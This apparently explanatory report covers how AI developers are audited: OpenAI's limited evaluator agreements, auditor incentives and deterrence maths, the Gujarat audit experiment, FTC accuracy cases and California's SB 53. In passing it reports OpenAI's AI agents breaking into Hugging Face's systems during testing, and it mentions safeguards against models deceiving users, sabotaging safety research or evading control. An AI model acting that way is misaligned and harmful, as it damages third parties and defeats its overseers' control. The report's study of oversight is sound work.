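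- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. It can sample records from that run and set its own priorities within it.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misalignment. Both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more access.
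- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

Apollo's four claims are specific enough to be proven wrong, unlike those in most safety announcements. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the scope of METR's actual work was "less expansive." A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two organizations agreeing on what it will cover.

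Altman had pledged to match Anthropic, so the September promises can be compared with the November terms point by point.

| Term | September promises | November agreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | Continuing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Systems | Access like an employee's | Material chosen for each assessment, and no access to Slack, where staff message each other |
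| Staff | Access like an employee's | OpenAI chooses or approves the staff whom Apollo and Transluce can talk to |
| Purpose | Checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments, among other tasks | Specific studies of models, training and tests, with no check on whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments |
| Publication | Editorial independence, with protection for sensitive information | Apollo publishes two reports, which OpenAI can redact. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

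OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team.

Apollo's publication terms are more generous than its access terms. OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employee interviews only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

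That rule has some merit, because a chat with an engineer is weak evidence, while an attestation is a formal statement that OpenAI would find hard to disown if it proved false. But the rule also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its employees have revealed, and perhaps a good idea of who revealed it. METR had proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

OpenAI said it had tried to balance deep access with security, confidentiality, oversight and the independence of the assessments, and that the industry had not yet agreed on norms for such assessments. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. thezvi thinks they plausibly fulfil the accord but fall well short of employee-level access. Mikita Balesni, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, recalled asking colleagues why assessors were still negotiating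 over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more, and getting no good answer.

The agreements still improve on what came before. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident began with two days, and Apollo's team will have four months. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the terms quoted by thezvi, called the agreements reasonable collaborations. If OpenAI treats them as a trial and widens access in 2027, the gap will matter less.

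### Payment, closeness and time

METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it does accept free use of their models. It used about $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face investigation. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, while another part of Accenture was helping Anthropic sell its AI tools to businesses. Neither company's press releases mentioned the conflict. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI will be OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi considers its work closer to contracting than to independent evaluation. But Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more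 than $5 billion, so it isn't simply trying to please OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry. They also recommend standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a rule requiring large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, with a system for rating and assigning evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five elements of a law. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

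Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, says giving auditors desks and badges is a recipe for "cultural capture", because people find it hard to criticise colleagues they like. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't replace one it dislikes.

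Companies' stronger bargaining position also lets them give evaluators little time. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, SecureBio agreed to test it in five business days but got four, so SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms, and that only legal requirements would change this.

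### Protection from retaliation

Employees who help an evaluator may have more to lose than the evaluator. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three have since criticised the November agreements for making it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Whether or not OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell Apollo or METR. A promise of staff access is less useful if staff are afraid to talk, so protection would have to cover them as well as the evaluators.

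Researchers with no contract risk losing their accounts or being threatened with a lawsuit, because deliberately provoking a public model into dangerous behaviour may break the company's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, rules that protect researchers from such consequences if they act in good faith and follow established practices. These conditions are meant to ensure that if a test causes a break-in at another company, as tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic have done, the victim can still hold someone responsible.

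## What makes companies and auditors report honestly?

Access and publication rights let an evaluator expose a company's false claims. Incentives largely determine whether the company makes such claims anyway and whether the evaluator does the work needed to find them.

### The size of the penalty

Suppose a developer gains *G* if a false claim about its testing escapes detection and loses *R* if an audit exposes it. If the chance of detection is *p*, lying earns the developer (1 − *p*)*G* − *pR* on average, and honesty earns it nothing. A developer that cares only about its average profit, which economists call risk-neutral, does at least as well by telling the truth when

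*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *R*)

This is the earlier rule for binding claims, except that here exposure costs the company its gain as well as the penalty.

Karamuk and colleagues apply the formula to a list that hides one bad item. If an audit opens a random 10% of the list, the chance of detection is 10% and the penalty must be at least nine times the gain. If the developer can secretly draw five samples and publish the best, the chance of detection falls to one in 100,000 and the penalty must be at least 99,999 times the gain. For a claim that wins $10 million of business, the minimum penalty rises from $90 million to almost $1 trillion.

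| Chance that one draw exposes the company | Penalty needed with one draw, as a multiple of the gain | Penalty needed with five hidden draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 | About 3.2 million |
| 10% | 9 | 99,999 |
| 50% | 1 | 31 |
| 65% | 0.54 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The 65% row covers a sample of 100 from 1,000 transcripts, ten of which are bad. A company with many failures to hide is therefore fairly easy to deter, even with a modest fine, but a company with only one is hard to deter, and hidden draws make it practically impossible. Preventing repeated draws is usually more practical than raising the penalty, because it costs little and no court will impose a fine of 99,999 times the gain.

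Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose they catch 10% of dishonest companies but wrongly condemn 5% of honest ones. Because honest companies now risk the penalty too, the penalty has to be 18 times the gain from lying, instead of nine, to deter it. If auditors condemned honest and dishonest companies equally often, no penalty would deter anyone.

The formula also treats a company as one person. A manager who approves a false claim may collect a bonus and leave before anyone discovers that it was false, and the shareholders then pay the penalty.

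### Audits without a binding promise

The formula takes the chance of detection as given, but someone has to decide to carry out each audit. Suppose many developers each send a regulator a claim about testing, and the regulator can audit any of them for $100,000. An audit always exposes a false claim, and exposing it prevents $1 million of harm. A developer gains $100,000 from a false claim that goes undetected and loses $900,000 from one that is exposed.

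If every developer were honest, audits would find nothing and the regulator would save money by stopping. Once it stopped, every developer could lie safely. If they all lied, each $100,000 audit would prevent $1 million of harm, so the regulator would audit everyone, and developers would go back to telling the truth. Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed an early version in 1962 for inspections under arms control agreements.

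The game has only one equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour. In it, both sides are unpredictable:

- One developer in ten lies. An audit then prevents 10% × $1 million = $100,000 of harm on average, exactly what it costs, so the regulator has no reason to audit either more or less.
- The regulator audits one claim in ten. This is *G* / (*G* + *R*), the rate at which lying and honesty pay equally well.

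Nine percent of all developers therefore lie and get away with it. Some changes that look helpful make no difference to this result.

| Situation | Claims audited | Developers that lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 10% | 10% |
| The penalty is $9.9 million instead of $900,000 | 1% | 10% |
| An audit costs $50,000 instead of $100,000 | 10% | 5% |
| Catching a false claim is worth less to the auditor than the audit costs | None | All |
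| The regulator must audit 11% of claims | 11% | None |

When the regulator chooses how often to audit, a higher penalty doesn't reduce lying, because the regulator audits less until lying is as attractive as it was before. If something else fixes the audit rate, such as a budget the regulator has to spend, a higher penalty does deter lying.

The last row shows the value of a strategic commitment. With a binding audit rate of 11%, a lie gains the developer $100,000 89% of the time and costs it $900,000 the other 11%, an average loss of $10,000. No developer lies as a result, and the regulator spends an average of $11,000 per developer. Without the commitment, audits and undetected harm together cost $100,000 per developer.

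David Baron and David Besanko's 1984 model of regulated companies assumed that a regulator could bind itself to an audit policy in advance. Michael Graetz, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde dropped that assumption in a 1986 model of tax compliance. In *Auditing without Commitment* (1997), Fahad Khalil studied what contract someone should offer if they can't promise to audit it. In his model some cheating always remains, because if no one cheated, auditing would never be worth the cost.

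The regulator in the example would be tempted to break its promise every year, because at an audit rate of 11% its audits never catch anyone, and a finance ministry looking for savings would notice. The IRS faced this kind of pressure when it cut its random sample of tax returns for lack of auditors. A promise to audit therefore needs enforcement as much as a developer's promise to test does. A legislature could fix the rate and the budget by law. The regulator could also select companies with a public random value on a set date, so that anyone could see which audit reports were missing.

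Real regulators are somewhat less calculating than the one in the model. They deal with the same companies for years, and a reputation for auditing may be worth more to them than the savings from skipping a few audits.

### Auditors hired by the company they check

A private auditor may have less reason than a regulator to look for problems. If the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor can lose a client by catching a false claim. The game then reaches the outcome in the fourth row of the table, where no real audits take place and every company cheats, although the auditor may still issue reports.

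Research on credit ratings provides some evidence that who pays for an assessment can affect its result. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, who compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

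Duflo and colleagues' article is mainly about an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hires and pays its auditors, who visit three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and write a report.

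The rules included several safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, while an honest one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them. The plants' owners sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on them, and lost.

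### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. The new system worked like this:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to accept it.
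2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the 20%, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

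Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also checked a sample of the plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' findings in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler. The back-checks found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Most of the reported readings were just below it, low enough to comply but not so low that they looked suspicious.

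| At the end of the second year | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audit reports over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain this, because many firms worked in both groups and reported differently when their incentives differed. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants to which it had been assigned.

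The plants in the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because these plants had a record of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty.

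The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The drop in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had reason to fear a penalty once reports were accurate. Closure notices and orders to cut off electricity made up over 70% of the regulator's responses when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but fewer than 10% when it exceeded the limit by less than half. Plants slightly above the limit therefore still had little to fear from accurate reports.

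The experiment's main weakness is that it tested the reforms together, so it's unclear how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the assigned plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time might have caused the jump.

They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep the money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even with back-checks. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, an assigned auditor would have a reason to make up the numbers.

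The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. In both groups, about 30% of the plants filed no report in a given year. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though the estimate rests mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does.

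Related work by the same researchers found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even under the old system in Gujarat. The market therefore rewarded a reputation for accuracy to some extent, but this did not prevent widespread false reporting.

### Sampling rules for financial auditors

Companies listed on US stock markets also choose and pay their auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left that arrangement in place but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This nonprofit decides who may audit such companies, inspects their audits and can fine auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

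The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, which dates from 1983, sets the rules for audit sampling. The auditor draws the sample, and every item in the population must have an opportunity to be selected. Random selection is one acceptable method. For tests of account balances, the auditor may also use "haphazard" selection, which means picking items without a system but also without deliberate bias. The standard doesn't require a published seed or a draw that outsiders can reproduce, so investors have to trust the auditor and the PCAOB's inspectors.

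The standard is stricter than most descriptions of AI testing about which population an auditor samples from. Sampling the entries a company recorded can't reveal missing ones, according to the standard, so an auditor looking for unrecorded sales has to sample from something else, such as shipping documents. For the developer that listed 10,000 of its 14,000 transcripts, the auditor would draw the sample from billing records and then ask for the matching transcripts.

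The treatment of an item that the auditor can't examine depends on the kind of test:

- When testing whether a company followed its own procedures, the auditor should ordinarily count the item as a failure. If the developer couldn't produce 12 of its 500 sampled transcripts, the failure rate would be at least 2.4%.
- When testing amounts of money, the auditor can ignore the item if treating it as wrong wouldn't change the conclusion. If it would, the auditor should look for other evidence.

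In the second kind of test, the auditor must also consider whether the gap is evidence about the risk of fraud or the honesty of management. Under NoCherry, the protocol for verifiable random samples, any gap fails the audit. A fixed rule gives a dishonest company less room to argue, but it also gives an honest company no way to explain a lost file.

The standard also requires auditors to extend what they find in a sample to the whole population. An auditor who finds $3,000 of overstatements in a sample of 50 items from 1,000 should estimate $60,000 in total. Many reports on AI testing skip this step. A developer that finds two serious failures in a sample of 500 transcripts and fixes both should still estimate that the full set of 10,000 contains about 40.

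The standard's example of a good result tolerates a 5% failure rate, which may be acceptable in approving invoices but is much too lenient for dangerous failures, such as bad advice on drug doses. An auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the true rate is probably acceptable. A population with a failure rate of exactly 5% would produce such a clean sample about 5% of the time. By this standard, an auditor could accept the 10,000 transcripts even if they contained nearly 500 serious failures.

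The board's staff reported that in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the audit firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% the year before. For the four largest firms, the figure was 20%. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. Even so, inspectors found these failures in a profession with licences, detailed standards and regular inspections, none of which AI evaluators have yet.

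### Auditors' liability

Auditors can also face lawsuits. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who had carelessly certified false accounts did not owe damages for negligence to a lender with whom they had no contract. The lender could still sue them for fraud. The Securities Act of 1933 went further and let buyers of newly issued shares sue accountants who had certified materially false statements, unless the accountants could show that they had investigated reasonably.

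The largest loss a firm risks may be its whole business. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed. Duflo and colleagues take the recent history of US finance as evidence that even a market of a few large firms with reputations to lose doesn't reliably produce accurate reports without a regulator.

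The deterrence formula applies to auditors too. An auditor that files a false report saves work and keeps the client, but it faces a penalty if someone finds out. In the Gujarat reforms, random assignment and the central fund removed the reward for leniency, back-checks raised the chance of detection, and accuracy pay lowered earnings for the auditors whose readings differed most from the back-checks.

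Lawsuits would be a weak deterrent for most AI evaluators. A nonprofit with $5 million can't lose more than $5 million, however much harm its mistaken approval causes. It might also respond to the threat by refusing hard assignments or writing reports too vague to be wrong. Losing a licence is a more proportionate penalty, because the evaluator loses all its future work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. It would be a nonprofit, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

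### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 there was a dispute about security audits, which many technology companies need before other businesses will buy from them. Under SOC 2, a common standard, an independent auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. The start-up Delve sells software that helps companies get through such audits.

In *Delve*, published in March, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused the company Delve of selling fake compliance. DeepDelver writes as an employee of a Delve client and relies on reports that Delve allegedly exposed in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer alleges that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods ended and that the reports marked controls as effective despite missing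 evidence, for example on who had access to systems. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports a further allegation that supposedly US-based auditors were shells for foreign certification mills.

Delve denies the accusations. It said that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the writer called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, blamed a "targeted cyberattack" by someone who had bought the service under false pretences and stolen company data. He also conceded that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", apologised to customers, and offered them free new audits and a new network of auditors. The start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways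 with the company.

The accusations come from an anonymous writer, not a court or regulator. Some of the arrangement isn't in dispute, however. If Delve can offer its customers a new network of auditors, it has some influence over who audits them, and both Delve and its customers want the customers to pass. The customers' own customers rely on the reports but neither choose nor pay the auditor. According to The Tech, some of Delve's customers process health data, so a false report could leave such a company believing that it complies with US privacy law when it doesn't.

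If the allegations are true, the simplest of them would have been easy to check. Anyone with access to both dates could have compared the date of an auditor's conclusion with the end of the observation period, without any expertise, but nobody outside seems to have done so publicly until the reports leaked. Routine back-checks on a random 20% of reports would have had a good chance of finding the problem earlier.

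### Applying the lessons to AI

Developers of AI models generally choose their own evaluators, as plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors. Even an evaluator that takes no payment from them, such as METR, needs their permission to see anything. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Anthropic's proposed system for rating and assigning evaluators partly resembles the random assignment in Gujarat.

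Back-checks would work well on any judgement that a second evaluator can repeat. Suppose an evaluator reads 500 transcripts and deliberately overlooks ten serious failures. If another evaluator rereads a random 100, it has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. The second reading takes a fifth as much work as the first, and the first evaluator has to be careful with all 500 because it can't know which ones the other will read.

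But pollution is easier to check than most AI risks. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same substances at the same outlets with the same methods, and the law set a limit for each substance. Two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, and a bonus for agreeing with the back-checker would then reward conformity. Paying auditors for accuracy makes sense when they mark transcripts or rerun a test with stated settings, but not yet when they judge overall risk.

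Random assignment also needs many auditors and many companies. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked with several hundred plants in the first year. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and few evaluators have the skills to assess them. Each assignment would also expose one company's secrets to an evaluator that may work for a rival next. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI. For example, an evaluator could stay with a developer for three years with no possibility of renewal, so it would have nothing to gain from pleasing the developer.

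It would also be hard to detect false reports in AI by looking for a cluster of results just below the limit. The cluster was visible in Gujarat because auditors had filed hundreds of reports against the same limits. Each AI developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and publishes a few results a year, so a score slightly under the threshold could easily be genuine.

The plants that reduced their pollution were those most likely to be punished by the regulator, which had cut off power or water to about 10% of the plants studied in the year before the experiment. With better audits, the regulator could tell which plants deserved that treatment. An AI developer that receives a bad but accurate report has a comparable reason to change only if a customer, an insurer or a government will act on it.

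## Which laws hold a developer to its statements about testing?

Until California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026, US regulators mostly had to use general laws against deceiving customers to challenge false statements about AI testing. Most enforcement still relies on those general laws.

### False claims to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), defines deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company also needs evidence for a claim when it makes the claim. The FTC can therefore win a case by showing that the company had no sound basis for its accuracy figure, without establishing the product's true accuracy.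 This helps with claims about testing, because the company usually holds all the records.

Workado sells software that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It advertised more than 98% accuracy on text of all kinds. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the underlying model could reliably classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. On non-academic AI-generated text, it was right about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Under the settlement, Workado may not make accuracy claims without reliable evidence, which it must keep. As first proposed, the order would also require the company to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. The commissioners approved the final order 3–0, according to the FTC.

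IntelliVision advertised that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, was trained on millions of faces, and had "zero gender or racial bias". According to the FTC's case, described in the Federal Register's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the software did not rank among the hundred best algorithms in government tests. It was trained on only 100,000 faces, and its error rates differed substantially by sex and race.

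Under an FTC order, IntelliVision may now make claims about accuracy or bias only if qualified people have tested the software objectively, using methods that experts accept. It must also document all such testing, including the dates and results, the method, the number and source of the images, and any information that contradicts the results. The commissioners approved the order 5–0, according to the FTC. The order binds only IntelliVision. If a similar duty applied to a developer that drew twenty samples of 500 transcripts and published only the clean one, the developer would have to keep records of the other nineteen, and the FTC could demand them.

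Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, wrote separately about IntelliVision's claim of zero bias. He argued that people disagree about what makes software biased, and that unequal error rates are only one possible definition. Because IntelliVision hadn't said which meaning it intended, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation. The same reasoning could apply to "random". A reasonable customer would assume the developer had drawn its sample once, so publishing the best of twenty random draws could be deceptive even though each draw was random.

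Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of seriously false output) below 1 in 100,000, and four major Texas hospitals gave it their patients' data. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled allegations that the company's accuracy claims were false, misleading or deceptive, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). For five years Pieces must explain what any such figure means and how the company calculated it, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. It also must not misrepresent its testing methods. Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by its figure, according to the HIPAA Journal.

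The explanation matters because proving such a low rate takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. An advertisement that gives only the rate leaves out whether anyone checked that many summaries and which errors counted as severe.

The FTC's descriptions of its two orders mention no fine. The Texas settlement included none, although state law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. A company therefore risks little with a first false claim, but more with a second, because the FTC can seek civil penalties for violating a final order. The standards for AI performance claims are still developing, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), so companies can't be sure how much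 evidence is enough.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The agency declined to give details or say whether it had found any violation. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands also cover marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Those materials could be important, because a deception case usually depends on what the company told the public.

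### California's safety frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and must then follow it.

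A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

The law requires these companies to describe their testing in several places:

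- The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it approaches using third parties to assess risks and safeguards.
- A report must accompany each new frontier model, summarising the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.
- The state's Office of Emergency Services must receive regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from the company's internal use of its models. The public can't see these.

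None of this specifies how a developer must test. A company could summarise its results without giving the sample, settings or exclusions, the details that graders most often found missing from voluntary reports. Under the law's wording, a company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

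The ban on false statements is stricter. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The larger companies also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, which protects a company that makes an honest mistake, as Anthropic apparently did when its search missed a set of transcripts.

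Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. If a false statement is worth $10 million and exposure would cost the company that gain plus $1 million, lying is profitable on average unless the chance of exposure is at least 91%. The state might count several false statements as separate violations, which would raise the total penalty.

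Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One required annual third-party audits from 2030. According to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that date was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception.

A company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. As the rule is worded, the company could lower a standard, release a model under the new one and publish the justification a few weeks later. Critics can still compare the two published versions, which they can't do when a company quietly abandons a pledge.

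A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the law's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This argument is somewhat persuasive for interviews and blog posts, but less so for the framework and the model reports, because the larger companies have to publish those. Even in these documents, though, it is safer for a company to write vaguely than precisely.

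### Employees who report a violation

Because no auditor checks these documents, enforcement under SB 53 depends heavily on employees. The law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager that they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

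The list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. This part of the law would protect an OpenAI engineer who told the Attorney General that a published claim is false, but not one who told Apollo or METR. The whistleblower rules don't cover the evaluators either, because legislators removed contractors before the bill passed. Embedded evaluators therefore have to rely mainly on the terms they negotiate with the company.

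### The Midas Project's complaint

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public accusation under SB 53, made about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. For models in that category, the framework required safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving users or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

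OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said that the safety report published with the model had clarified it. Its tests and internal experts had found that the model lacked this autonomy. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on indirect tests.

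The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The good-faith exception might not settle this argument. It covers false statements, but failing to follow a framework is a separate violation with no such exception, so OpenAI would need a court to accept its reading of the framework. Under Ferguson's approach to advertising, a company that makes an ambiguous claim is responsible for every reasonable reading of it. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the same principle applies to frameworks. If it doesn't apply, companies have a reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate.

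The Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He summarized the law as requiring a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and not violate it, though the company may change the plan.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

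California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Attorney General Rob Bonta had already subpoenaed OpenAI while monitoring the industry's compliance with state laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

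The suit appears to rest at least partly on older law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating a ban on "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments. The case is only weeks old, and the allegations are unproven.

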